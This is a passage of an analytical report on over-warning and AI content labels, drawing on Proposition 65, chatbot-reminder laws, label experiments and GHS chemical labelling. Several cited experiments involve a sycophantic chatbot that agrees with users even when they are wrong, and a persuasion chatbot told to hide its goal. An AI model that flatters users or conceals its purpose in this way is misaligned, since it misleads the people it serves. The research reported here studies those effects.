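California's Proposition 65, passed in 1986, is a well-documented case of over-warning. It applies to businesses with ten or more employees, according to the *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2015) from the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), the state agency in charge of the law. These businesses must warn people before knowingly and intentionally exposing them to any chemical that the state lists as known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. Private citizens can sue a business that fails to warn, and the law gives them an incentive to do so.

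In 2016 OEHHA adopted a short warning for products with little room on the label. It could read "WARNING: Cancer and Reproductive Harm", followed by a web address, and didn't have to name a chemical. Businesses soon put it on refrigerators, washing machines, luggage and guitars, according to OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2021), and one hunting and fishing shop posted it at the front entrance.

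OEHHA wrote to some of these businesses to ask what they were warning about. By March 2023 it had sent 40 letters, 33 of them to users of the short warning. Most of the businesses did not identify an exposure likely to need a warning, according to OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023). An appliance maker said that many of the chemicals were in interior parts that a customer might never touch, and that it included the warning "out of an abundance of caution". A guitar maker used the same phrase about two chemicals in its paint. A pet bed company told a customer who called that nothing in the product could cause cancer, but wrongly said that it had to put the warning on everything.

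The companies had a financial reason to warn. Suppose, with invented figures, that printing the warning costs a company $500 and a lawsuit would cost it $50,000. The warning is then worth printing whenever the chance of being sued without it is above 1%, even if the product is almost certainly harmless. Finding out whether customers are exposed might cost more than the warning. These decisions make sense for each company, but together they make the warning useless to shoppers.

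Some shoppers did want to use the warning. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people who were making face masks out of vacuum cleaner filters noticed the warning on the filters and asked OEHHA which chemical they would be breathing in, because the label didn't name it. In April 2023 OEHHA counted 440 public inquiries about warnings. Of the consumer inquiries, 79% were requests for more information about a specific product, and in two-thirds of those cases the warning didn't name a chemical. But people who write to a regulator are more interested than most. A shop worker told OEHHA that other customers were "numb to the warning labels" and didn't care at all.

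OEHHA first tried to fix this in January 2021, when it proposed allowing the short warning only on products with no more than five square inches of label space and requiring it to name a chemical. OEHHA ran out of time to complete the process, let the proposal lapse in May 2022 and started again the next year. Under the rules that took effect on 1 January 2025, the short warning must name at least one chemical for each type of harm, as the law firm Seyfarth's *California Proposition 65* (2025) explains. Businesses have until 1 January 2028 to change over. OEHHA originally planned to give them two years but extended this to three, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024).

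OEHHA expects that businesses required to name a chemical will first check whether there is one, and that some will find they don't need a warning. In an earlier survey it commissioned, 66% of people found a warning with specific names more helpful. That supports naming the chemical, but it is little evidence of whether companies will warn less. The California Chamber of Commerce helped lead a coalition of 119 organizations against the 2021 proposal, arguing that it would raise costs without fixing over-warning (CalChamber, 2022). It is too early to tell who is right, because many products may still carry the old warning.

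Polsky and Schwarzman argue in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* that Proposition 65 has reduced people's exposure to toxic chemicals despite the proliferation of warnings. A manufacturer that doesn't want the word "cancer" on its product can remove the chemical, which protects even customers who never read labels. It's harder to see an equivalent benefit from AI labels, because a publisher could avoid the label by using less AI and still publish a picture that is just as misleading.

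Publishers may well start labelling when in doubt, though, because leaving a required label off a deepfake breaks EU law, while an unnecessary label seldom gets anyone into trouble. Instagram and Facebook also now reduce the reach of realistic AI content without a label, which gives people another reason to add one. The experiments in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* suggest that a label makes viewers think less of the content, which may deter some publishers. But the guitar maker printed a cancer warning even though that ought to put off customers too.

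### How many labels point to a deception?

In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 posts, AI made 250, and 10 of those are deceptive. If the platform labels all 250, 4% of its labels are on deceptive posts. If it labels only 50 realistic fakes, including all 10 deceptive posts, the share rises to 20%.

| Rule | Labels | Deceptive posts labelled | Share of labels on deceptive posts | AI posts left unlabelled |
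|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-made posts | 250 | 10 | 4% | 0 |
| Realistic fakes only | 50 | 10 | 20% | 200 |
| Realistic fakes only, with two deceptive posts missed | 48 | 8 | 17% | 202 |

A viewer who checks every labelled post would check 25 posts for each deception found under the broad rule and 5 under the narrow one. If each check takes a minute, most people under the broad rule would decide, fairly sensibly, to stop checking long before they found anything.

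The narrower rule has several drawbacks. Two hundred AI posts lose their label, so a buyer who prefers hand-drawn illustrations can no longer tell which ones AI made. Viewers may also mistake the unlabelled AI posts for human work. And somebody has to decide what counts as a realistic fake. The last row shows what happens if that person misjudges two of the deceptive posts. The label still looks much more informative than under the broad rule, but those two posts circulate without one.

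Even under the narrow rule, 80% of the labels are on posts that deceive nobody. Whether these count as false alarms depends on what viewers think the label means. If they take "AI" to mean that AI made the post, the label is correct every time. But viewers who take it to mean "fake" will find it wrong four times out of five, or 24 times out of 25 under the broad rule, and may stop believing it even if the platform applies it without error.

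### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some laws require companies to repeat the same notice to the same person. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation that they aren't communicating with a human, though they need not give this opening notice more than once a day. If the conversation continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, sets the same three-hour interval for users the operator knows to be minors. California's reminder must also suggest taking a break.

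Most conversations presumably end well before the three-hour reminder. Somebody who chats for twenty minutes every evening would never see it, but would see the opening notice 365 times a year. Vance and colleagues found that attention to security warnings recovers only partly after a day, so these users will probably stop noticing the opening notice. Over-warning is a problem here too, because people who deliberately open a companion app already know they're talking to a chatbot.

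Legislators adopted such rules because they worried that chatbots can harm people's mental and physical health. A reminder could plausibly help a child who has begun to treat the chatbot as a person, or an adult who has lost track of time. But Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in an opinion article in February 2026 that mandatory reminders may be useless or even harmful. Laestadius says in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that it would be a mistake to expect reminders to greatly reduce risk for users who knowingly seek out a chatbot.

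The harm would depend on the conversation. Someone who turned to a chatbot out of loneliness may feel worse when told that nobody is there, while a reminder in a less emotional conversation might do little damage. Kokal (2026), who interviewed Laestadius for Milwaukee's public radio station, also reports a concern that people who remember they are talking to a machine may confide more in it, without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer. Campos-Castillo also pointed to the last message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. One case can't show what reminders do, and the two researchers want more studies of how to word and time them.

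*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (June 2026) tested a constant notice instead of a periodic one. The experiment analysed responses from 2,610 people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter and agree with its users. Some saw no banner, and others saw one that stayed above the chat throughout. The simplest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Reminding people what they are talking to may therefore not be enough, even when they still notice the reminder.

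### Has anyone measured fatigue with AI labels?

There is very little direct evidence that people will stop noticing AI labels, though many expect it. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, predicts that people will scroll past AI labels as they do other constant signals, and compares the labels to cookie notices on websites. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* treats AI labels as similar to computer warnings, to which people habituate quickly. Both papers argue from analogy, and neither offers measurements of AI labels over time.

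Most experiments on AI labels show them to people once. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* lists this among its limitations and notes that the effects might differ if people saw labels repeatedly or were more used to AI. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* recorded brain activity while people looked at faces labelled as AI-made or human-made. The early response was stronger when a face had either label, and did not clearly differ between the two. This suggests that a label may at first attract attention simply by being there, and habituation reduces this kind of response.

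In *A label does not change behavior. The design of a label does*, Szczesna mentions research from 2026 that found AI labels had significantly less influence on sharing after eighteen days. She gives no author, title or figures, so readers can't check how the researchers measured this or tell whether people had stopped noticing the labels or stopped caring about them. Apart from that study, no published experiment appears to have followed people's responses to AI labels over several weeks.

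The security experiments suggest that habituation to AI labels is likely. But a security warning interrupts people and makes them click on something, while an AI label sits in a corner and requires no action. People won't get tired of dismissing the label, but they may not notice it even the first time. Exposure could also be much heavier. Someone who scrolls through 200 posts a day, a quarter of them labelled, would pass 50 labels daily, as many as the warnings that students in the app-store experiment saw in two weeks.

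Some missed labels don't matter, though. The app-store students needed to read every warning because any of them could have listed a forbidden permission. Viewers lose little by ignoring the label on a cartoon or a holiday video, as long as they look for it when a post surprises them or they want to share it. People use the ingredients list on food in much the same way. But viewers fooled by a convincing fake may have no reason to look for the label.

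A good test of habituation to AI labels would show people a realistic feed for several weeks, then change the label's wording without telling them. Bravo-Lillo and co-authors ran a similar but much shorter test with computer dialogs in 2013. After a rapid series of identical messages, only 14% of participants immediately recognized that the content had changed. Testers could also ask people who noticed the new wording whether they believed the label, which would separate habituation from distrust.

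### Remedies

Showing warnings in fewer cases is the most direct remedy for over-warning, and it should also slow habituation because people see the label less often. Chemical regulators already do this on a small scale with precedence rules that drop a milder symbol when a stronger one applies. Meta did it when it moved the label for content that was only edited with AI into a menu. The drawback, as in the example above, is that some people want to know about the AI content that no longer carries a visible label.

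Varying the design has the best experimental support but conflicts with the purpose of a standard symbol. A viewer who has just learned to recognize "AI" in a corner shouldn't have to relearn it every week. Irfan counts differences in wording and placement between platforms as a problem for this reason. A compromise would keep the letters and position fixed but change the background colour or the words next to them, as cigarette packets keep a warning in the same place and change the picture. Animation would be tiresome on a quarter of all posts. Variation also can't make an uninformative label informative. If 96% of labels are on harmless posts, drawing attention back to them may only help people learn sooner that a label rarely indicates harm.

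Adding detail to labels may not solve the problem either. In comments on the EU's draft code, Miotto and Helberger cite research in which people wanted to know how AI had changed a picture and where it came from, but they warn that too much information can lead people to ignore warnings altogether. They recommend testing icons and messages on users before release. Irfan recommends repeating the tests whenever a platform redesigns its feed, because changing the layout or typeface can hide a label that people used to see.

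A platform could also show the notice when somebody is about to act, for instance when they press the share button. Szczesna argues that a label is useful only if it appears before people have made up their minds. But the app-store warnings appeared just before the download, and students still came to ignore many of them. Users also have to respond to cookie notices when they appear, and Irfan cites experiments in which many fell into a habit of always accepting. People might keep noticing a sharing prompt for longer, mainly because it would be rare. Someone who sees 250 labelled posts and shares five would get five prompts, and fewer still if the platform reserved them for realistic fakes. The prompt wouldn't warn people who believe a post but never share it.

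Software could notice some labels for people, because repetition doesn't make it overlook them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms' rules, found that some platforms let users control how much AI content appears in their feeds. A user chooses a setting once, and the software applies it to every post whose AI origin it can detect. For example, it might hide AI-made pictures in news reports but show them in an art feed. But a filter based on AI origin has the same weakness as a process label. It could hide an accurate AI-made flood warning and let through a deceptive post whose mark somebody had removed. People might then trust the remaining posts more than they should.

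The rules for which posts can be filtered and which get a visible label don't have to be the same. In the example, every AI-made post could carry a machine-readable mark, while only the 50 realistic fakes had a visible label. The buyer who prefers hand-drawn illustrations could filter out the other 200, and everyone else would see a fifth as many labels as if every AI-made post had one. EU law already sets separate conditions for marks and visible labels. For filters to work, platforms would have to keep the marks intact and offer the filter, and users would have to know about it.

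## What do AI labels change in what people believe and do?

Researchers divide the response to a warning into noticing it, understanding it, changing one's mind and acting, because a label can do well at one step and badly at the next. People who notice a warning may still misread it, doubt it, or understand it and carry on as before.

### From noticing a warning to acting on it

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) is a meta-analysis that pools 243 results from 66 articles. It gives the average correlation between warning labels and each step, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

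| Step | Labels that ask people to cut down or stop | Labels that ask people to use a product safely |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgement | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

If half of all people acted in line with the label, a correlation of 0.18 would correspond to about 59% of those who saw the label doing so, compared with 41% of those who didn't see it. For a correlation of 0.39, the figures would be about 70% and 30%. The correlation for behaviour can be higher than the one for judgement because the correlations for different steps don't all come from the same experiments, so they don't follow one group of people through every step.

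The difference in the last row may arise because putting on gloves to use a cleaner is presumably easier than giving up something enjoyable. Labels also worked better (0.49) when a wider campaign had prepared people for them. Platforms mostly introduced AI labels with little publicity, and many people in the focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* had not noticed them.

Strong reactions to a warning don't necessarily change beliefs about risk. In a meta-analysis of 57 studies with 42,854 participants, Noar (2020) compared pictorial cigarette warnings with text-only ones. The pictures made people think more about the risks, by 1.27 standard deviations, and raised fear and other negative feelings by 0.60. But they raised the perceived likelihood of harm by only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Another meta-analysis, *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, found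 that pictures held attention longer and provoked more resistance to the message, but didn't help people remember the text.

Effort also affects whether people follow a warning. In *Warning compliance*, McKenna (1988) gave people a chemistry task with a warning to wear a safety mask and gloves. Fewer complied when doing so took more effort. Seeing one other person comply, or fail to, also changed what participants did, whether the effort was high or low. With an AI label, people have to make the effort to leave the feed to find out where a picture came from, and those scrolling alone don't see whether anyone else does this.

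AI labels can get through the first step, at least in a laboratory. For *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska and colleagues showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces. Each face was labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or had no label, and some labels were deliberately wrong. Participants' eyes paused more often but more briefly on labelled faces, so they didn't look at them for longer overall. Besides the early brain response to any label described in the previous section, the researchers recorded a later one associated with re-evaluation, which was stronger for wrongly labelled faces than for unlabelled ones. A slower response linked to emotion didn't change.

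Brain responses to real and generated faces were otherwise equivalent, which suggests that the label mattered more than the face's origin. The result for wrong labels may not hold for convincing fakes, because the team chose generated faces that an online panel of 169 people had helped identify as reliably AI-looking. Participants could therefore sometimes have seen that a label was wrong.

### Do people believe labelled content less?

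In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt had 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it. These people rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the others did, and were slightly less interested in the policy. But the label had no measurable effect on support for the policy or on concern about online misinformation.

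The sample is better than most in this field because the researchers drew it at random from British addresses instead of relying on volunteers. But the survey took place in mid-2024, when about half the participants had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Some of them read a short, neutral explanation of it before the article, and this reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy from roughly 0.24 points to 0.08. The penalty may therefore have shrunk as people have become used to AI.

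Labels also do little to make an argument less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written messages about public policy on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* that these messages moved people's views by almost 10 points. Whether the label attributed them to AI or to a human expert made no difference, even though most participants believed the label.

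This isn't necessarily a failure. A good argument for letting colleges pay student athletes is just as good if a machine wrote it, and readers can judge its reasons without knowing who wrote it. The label would matter more if readers relied on the writer's honesty or experience.

The same thing happened with a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and they understood it to be speaking for a campaign. The researchers measured participants' support for the policy before and after the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

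| What participants saw | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | +12.6 |
| The EU's "AI generated" label | +13.1 |
| The label plus the chatbot's instructions | +6.3 |

People noticed the label. It appeared on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout, and 97.8% of those shown it remembered it. But it gave them almost no new information, because 98–99% of participants in every group, including those shown no label, knew they had talked to an AI. The researchers point out that a label might have more effect in a feed, where people often don't know who or what made a post.

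The instructions did give participants new information: the position the chatbot would defend, its method of persuasion and an order not to reveal its goal. People who read them argued back more in their own minds and thought worse of the campaign. A disclosure of intent is closer to a harm label than to a process label. Because it depends on the campaign reporting its instructions honestly, the researchers want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

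Warning people about a chatbot's behaviour doesn't always reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect, even on how people saw it. Warnings that the chatbot might agree with users too readily lowered trust in it by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and did little to reduce its influence. One possible reason is that people find it easier to resist a campaign trying to change their minds than a chatbot that tells them they are right.

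### When people know a video is fake

A recording differs from an argument because its value as evidence depends on its origin. A video of an official admitting to a bribe is strong evidence if a camera recorded it and no evidence if software generated it. Someone who believes a deepfake warning should therefore disregard the confession.

Many people are still influenced by a deepfake video after being warned that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. The first two used a video in which a fictional official, John Carter, confessed to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer admitted to eating meat. The researchers made real and deepfake versions from the same scripts, plus a control version of the bribery video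 with slot-machine noise over the incriminating words.

Some participants read beforehand that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The table shows how many judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video and warning | Bribery, second experiment | Eating meat, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
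| Deepfake, general reminder | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real, general reminder | 82.1% | Not tested |
| Real, wrongly flagged as a deepfake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Control, words obscured | 10.4% | Not tested |

The specific warning helped considerably, but about half of those who read it relied on the deepfake anyway. Many did so even though they believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

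The fictional setting might explain part of the result. Carter existed only in the experiment, so participants had no other information about him, and some may have answered as if they were following a story in which he was obviously guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. With a real politician, people would have other information and more reason to care whether the accusation was true.

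The table also shows that a mistaken warning reduced reliance on the real bribery video by about 24 percentage points, which would help a guilty official. The general reminder made people less willing to rely on a video without making them more likely to think it was fake, and the researchers advise against using such reminders.

Giving people more reasons to doubt a deepfake may not strengthen a warning about it. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes an experiment with a deepfake in which a supposed witness accused somebody of a crime. Undermining the witness's credibility did not make the warning more effective.

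### Do labels help people tell true from false?

Suppose people believe 60% of true posts and 40% of false ones, and a label reduces these figures to 50% and 30%. They now believe fewer false posts, but the gap is still 20 points, so they have become more suspicious of all posts without getting better at telling true from false. Researchers who tested only misleading posts would conclude that the label worked.

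Höltervennhoff and colleagues avoided this problem in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU a series of social media posts, each with a true or false caption and an AI-generated or human-made picture. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong or missing.

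| Post | Effect of having labels in the feed |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | People believed it less |
| True claim, AI picture | People believed it less |
| False claim, human-made picture | People believed it more |
| True claim, human-made picture | No clear change |

Only the first of these effects was an improvement, and it was small. People correctly rejected false claims shown with an AI picture 84.9% of the time when the picture was labelled and 82.1% when it wasn't.

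To combine the results, the researchers used a measure of how well people separate true from false:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of true claims that a person accepts, and $F$ is the share of false claims. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means the person can't tell true claims from false ones. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the two groups with them. Given how cautious participants were overall, these scores correspond roughly to accepting 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, but the labels didn't make people better at telling true claims from false ones.

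Participants seem to have taken the label as a sign that a post was false and its absence as a sign that it was true. In *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), Höltervennhoff says people become "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate". Yet 75.7% of those who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms. One weakness is that the researchers couldn't find enough true posts with AI pictures, so they rewrote the captions of false ones. Some of these posts may have looked odd for reasons unrelated to the label.

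Other experiments found that AI labels make people less likely to believe true content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which a total of 11,044 participants judged political news posts. Labels on AI images made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people science posts and found that an AI label made correct information less credible and false information more credible, as The Debrief reported. This is worse than an equal loss of credibility for both, because it narrows the gap between them.

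A label that lowers belief in true and false posts equally can still be useful, but only if most labelled posts are false. If 90 of 100 labelled posts were false, a drop of 10 percentage points in belief would prevent nine false beliefs for every true belief lost. If only 10 were false, nine true beliefs would be lost for every false one prevented. Most labelled posts are not false in an ordinary feed where cartoons, advertisements and holiday pictures carry the label. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, add that labels don't significantly reduce enjoyment of light entertainment but do lower the perceived quality of news and political content, regardless of its actual quality.

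Labels based on fact-checks have a better record. Martel and Rand's (2024) review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, concludes that they reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. Such a label addresses whether a claim is true, so a reader who disbelieves the claim because of it has understood the label correctly. LeeYouk describes a similar contrast in work by Wittenberg and co-authors. Labels about AI origin and labels about possible harm both lowered belief in misleading posts, but labels about AI origin alone hardly changed whether people intended to engage with the posts. Labels that mentioned possible harm were better at discouraging sharing.

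### Does more detail help?

If short labels mislead people, longer ones might help. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested this with news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Some participants saw a one-line disclosure, while others saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, confirmed that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. All participants also read articles with no disclosure.

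| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Source checks per 100 articles | 31 | 42 | 46 |

The detailed disclosure lowered trust only in lifestyle articles. The overall fall in subscriptions was not quite statistically significant, but the fall for articles that AI had largely written was. Yet 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed disclosure, and most of those who preferred the one-line version wanted a way to open the details.

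These numbers are rough. The researchers recruited 40 people around a research campus and excluded six who, despite being instructed to read the disclosure, hadn't noticed or read it in at least one session. Everyone read the articles without disclosures first, so boredom or growing suspicion may have affected their later answers.

Lower trust may also have been reasonable. AI had worked on every article in the experiment, including those without a disclosure, and people who read the long disclosure knew the most about its role. Trust that depends on readers not knowing how an outlet works may not be worth protecting, though an outlet losing subscribers might see the drop in trust as a reason to disclose less.

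The most encouraging result is that both disclosures seem to have prompted more participants to check the original source. Checking took almost no effort, since participants only had to use a token. Interviews suggest that they checked more out of curiosity about the topic than distrust. Still, the increase is what we would expect from McKenna's experiment with gloves, because people are more likely to take a precaution when it is easy. A platform could put a link to the original source beside the label.

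*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) describes drawbacks of both short and long AI disclosures. Readers who see a one-line disclosure know that AI was involved but not how, and may put effort into searching the text for signs of it. Readers may scroll past a long disclosure and assume that the outlet is open about its methods because it provided one.

The loss of trust also occurs outside news. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected AI use. It also describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI-written text mainly when they think they are seeing a mixture of human and AI work. In the original research, participants read Airbnb profiles that people had written. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only if participants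 believed the set was mixed. Most social media feeds are now mixed, so the effect probably applies there.

### What does a missing label mean?

In 2020 Pennycook and co-authors described an "implied truth effect". When some posts carry a fact-checker's warning, people place more trust in the posts without a warning, because they assume these have passed a check. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, the effect persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy.

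The equivalent for AI labels is the implied authenticity effect, in which people become more confident that an unlabelled picture is genuine. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it in Germany with Instagram-style posts. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI-generated images by about 0.27 standard deviations, and seeing labelled images raised that of unlabelled ones by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports larger experiments with American-style political news, which found the same kind of increase when only some AI images had labels.

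Such an inference is partly correct. If a share $a$ of posts is AI-made and coverage is $c$, so that a share $c$ of those posts carries a label, the share of unlabelled posts that AI made is

$$\frac{a(1-c)}{1-ac}$$

assuming that no human-made post is labelled by mistake. The table applies this to a feed of 1,000 posts, of which AI made 250.

| Coverage | Unlabelled AI posts | All unlabelled posts | Share made by AI |
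|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 1,000 | 1 in 4 |
| 50% | 125 | 875 | 1 in 7 |
| 90% | 25 | 775 | 1 in 31 |

If half of AI-made posts are labelled, a missing label makes AI involvement less likely, but a viewer who took it as proof that AI wasn't involved would be wrong about one in seven unlabelled posts. Even if 90% are labelled, someone who scrolls through 200 unlabelled posts a day would see about six made by AI.

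The bigger mistake is to assume that something is probably true because it is probably not AI-generated. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people became more willing to believe false claims with human-made pictures, even though those pictures were correctly left unlabelled. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on unlabelled headlines when others were labelled, so it may depend on whether the label concerns text or pictures.

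Average coverage can also be high while coverage of the posts that matter most is poor. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 250 AI posts are deceptive, and that 90% of the 240 harmless ones are labelled but only two of the deceptive ones are. Coverage is then 87%, but about 0.9% of labelled posts are deceptive AI posts, compared with 1.0% of unlabelled ones, so a viewer learns almost nothing about deception from the label. In practice, people who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid a label, and the audit of sensitive topics described earlier found platform labels on only about a third of deepfakes.

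A missing hazard pictogram on a chemical product means more than a missing AI label, because the supplier had to classify the product before selling it. If a bottle has a supplier's name and a proper label but no pictogram, a buyer can reasonably infer that somebody checked the evidence against the criteria and found that no pictogram was required. The inference can be wrong, since the evidence may be incomplete or the supplier careless, but there is a named company to hold responsible.

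An unlabelled post is like an unmarked jar of unknown liquid, which a trained worker wouldn't assume was safe to drink. Nobody had to classify the post before it appeared, and a viewer can't tell whether a person made it, a detector missed it or somebody removed the label.

### Would labels on human-made content help?

One response is to label human-made content as well, so that a missing label means "unknown". Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend exploring ways to certify authentic and credible information. Their example is YouTube, which can show "Captured with a camera" in a video's description if the file's C2PA metadata supports it. They also cite a review of 67 papers which found that people are more prone to doubt reliable news than to believe false news. If so, helping people trust genuine content could do more good than making them more suspicious.

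If enough people take part, labelling human-made posts as well as AI ones removes the reason to take a missing label as a sign of human work. In the feed of 1,000 posts, suppose half of the AI posts and half of the human-made ones have labels. That leaves 125 AI posts and 375 human-made ones without a label, so 1 in 4 unlabelled posts is AI-made, the same as in the whole feed. A missing label then gives no information about origin, and people would be right to read it as "unknown". But if only a tenth of human-made posts have a label, 125 of the 800 unlabelled posts are AI-made, or about 1 in 6, and people would still have some reason to take a missing label as a sign of human work.

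Uneven participation could also be unfair. News agencies can buy cameras that sign their pictures, but a witness with an old phone may have no way to prove that a video of police violence is real. If viewers come to expect a certificate, they may dismiss the witness's video for lacking one.

Somebody posting a fake wants to avoid the label "AI generated" and get the label "Made by a human", so a platform couldn't rely on uploaders to apply the second label honestly. It would need technical evidence from the camera or editing software, and even that can establish only how a file was made. Somebody could film a deepfake playing on a screen, and the camera would accurately record that it had captured a video.

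The most serious objection is that a "human-made" label is still a process label. A genuine photograph of an old riot, falsely dated to yesterday, would qualify for "Captured with a camera". People already believed false claims with human-made pictures more readily when nearby AI pictures were labelled, and a badge of authenticity could make this worse. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants confused the credibility of a provenance mark with that of the content.

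A label naming a human author may not make people more receptive, either. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* reports that the policy-message experiment compared an AI label, a human label and no label, and found none more persuasive than the others. Labels for human-made content seem most useful on photographs and recordings that people treat as evidence, if the labels give the date and place of capture. A viewer could then tell from the label that a photograph of a riot is not recent.

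## Does marking work when it is voluntary, and when the law requires it?

The people best placed to attach labels often have a reason not to. The chemical system addresses this with a United Nations text that countries are free to ignore and national laws that bind companies. The EU's AI rules also combine a voluntary document with a binding one.

### A voluntary text and binding laws

According to UNITAR's *Options for Legislation and Standard Setting to Implement the GHS* (2021), companies have to follow the GHS only where a law requires it. An EU regulation on classification, labelling and packaging requires it in most sectors outside transport. OSHA did the same for American workplaces in 2012, using the third edition. According to OSHA's *International Programs*, the agency updated its rules in 2024, mainly to match the seventh edition, although the United Nations had released the tenth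 the year before.

In transport, by contrast, treaties require the United Nations labels for dangerous goods on ships, aircraft and, in many countries, roads and railways. Most countries that have joined these treaties apply the same rules to domestic journeys, and the labels are used worldwide. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to binding rules, because transport labels had a head start of about fifty years and a country that ignored them would have trouble trading in chemicals at all.

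In other sectors, adoption is slow. In 2002 the United Nations agreed to encourage all countries to implement the GHS by 2008 (Persson, 2017). In March 2025 it was still not operational in more than 120 countries, most of them developing countries or economies in transition (UNITAR, 2025). 3E, a company that sells compliance services, puts the number of countries that have implemented it at more than 80 (*We help you comply with different national GHS implementations*). The two figures add up to more than the 193 members of the United Nations, so they probably use different definitions of implementation.

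Some countries that have adopted the GHS also have large gaps in coverage. UNITAR (2024) notes that a country can choose which of four sectors to cover: workplaces, agriculture, transport and consumer products. A country may therefore require GHS labels in its factories but not on the pesticides its farm workers use.

Poverty and weak institutions explain much of the failure to implement the GHS. PreventionWeb reports research that links this failure to low income per person, low regulatory capacity and little dependence on trade. Few governments seem to oppose the system. Persson found broad support for it, and UNITAR has helped El Salvador, Peru and Tanzania to draft laws.

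UNITAR's *The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024) quotes the current target from the Global Framework on Chemicals, a voluntary agreement reached in Bonn in September 2023. The target is for all governments to have implemented the GHS in all relevant sectors by 2030 "as appropriate for their national circumstances", which gives them wide discretion. Unless many countries have acted since UNITAR's count, about 30 a year would have to implement the GHS to meet the target, compared with an average of about four a year since 2003.

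Eco-Business' *Global chemicals conference adopts measures to track progress, accelerate action on chemicals* (2026) reports that a conference in November 2026 adopted the framework's first indicators for measuring progress towards some of its targets. A document from Japan's Ministry of the Environment includes a proposal to count the countries that have partially and fully implemented the GHS, which would at least show how far implementation falls short. Funding is a bigger problem, and Arete News' *Global chemicals pact advances as persistent pollution concerns grow* (2026) describes both financing and implementation as uncertain.

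### What American inspectors find

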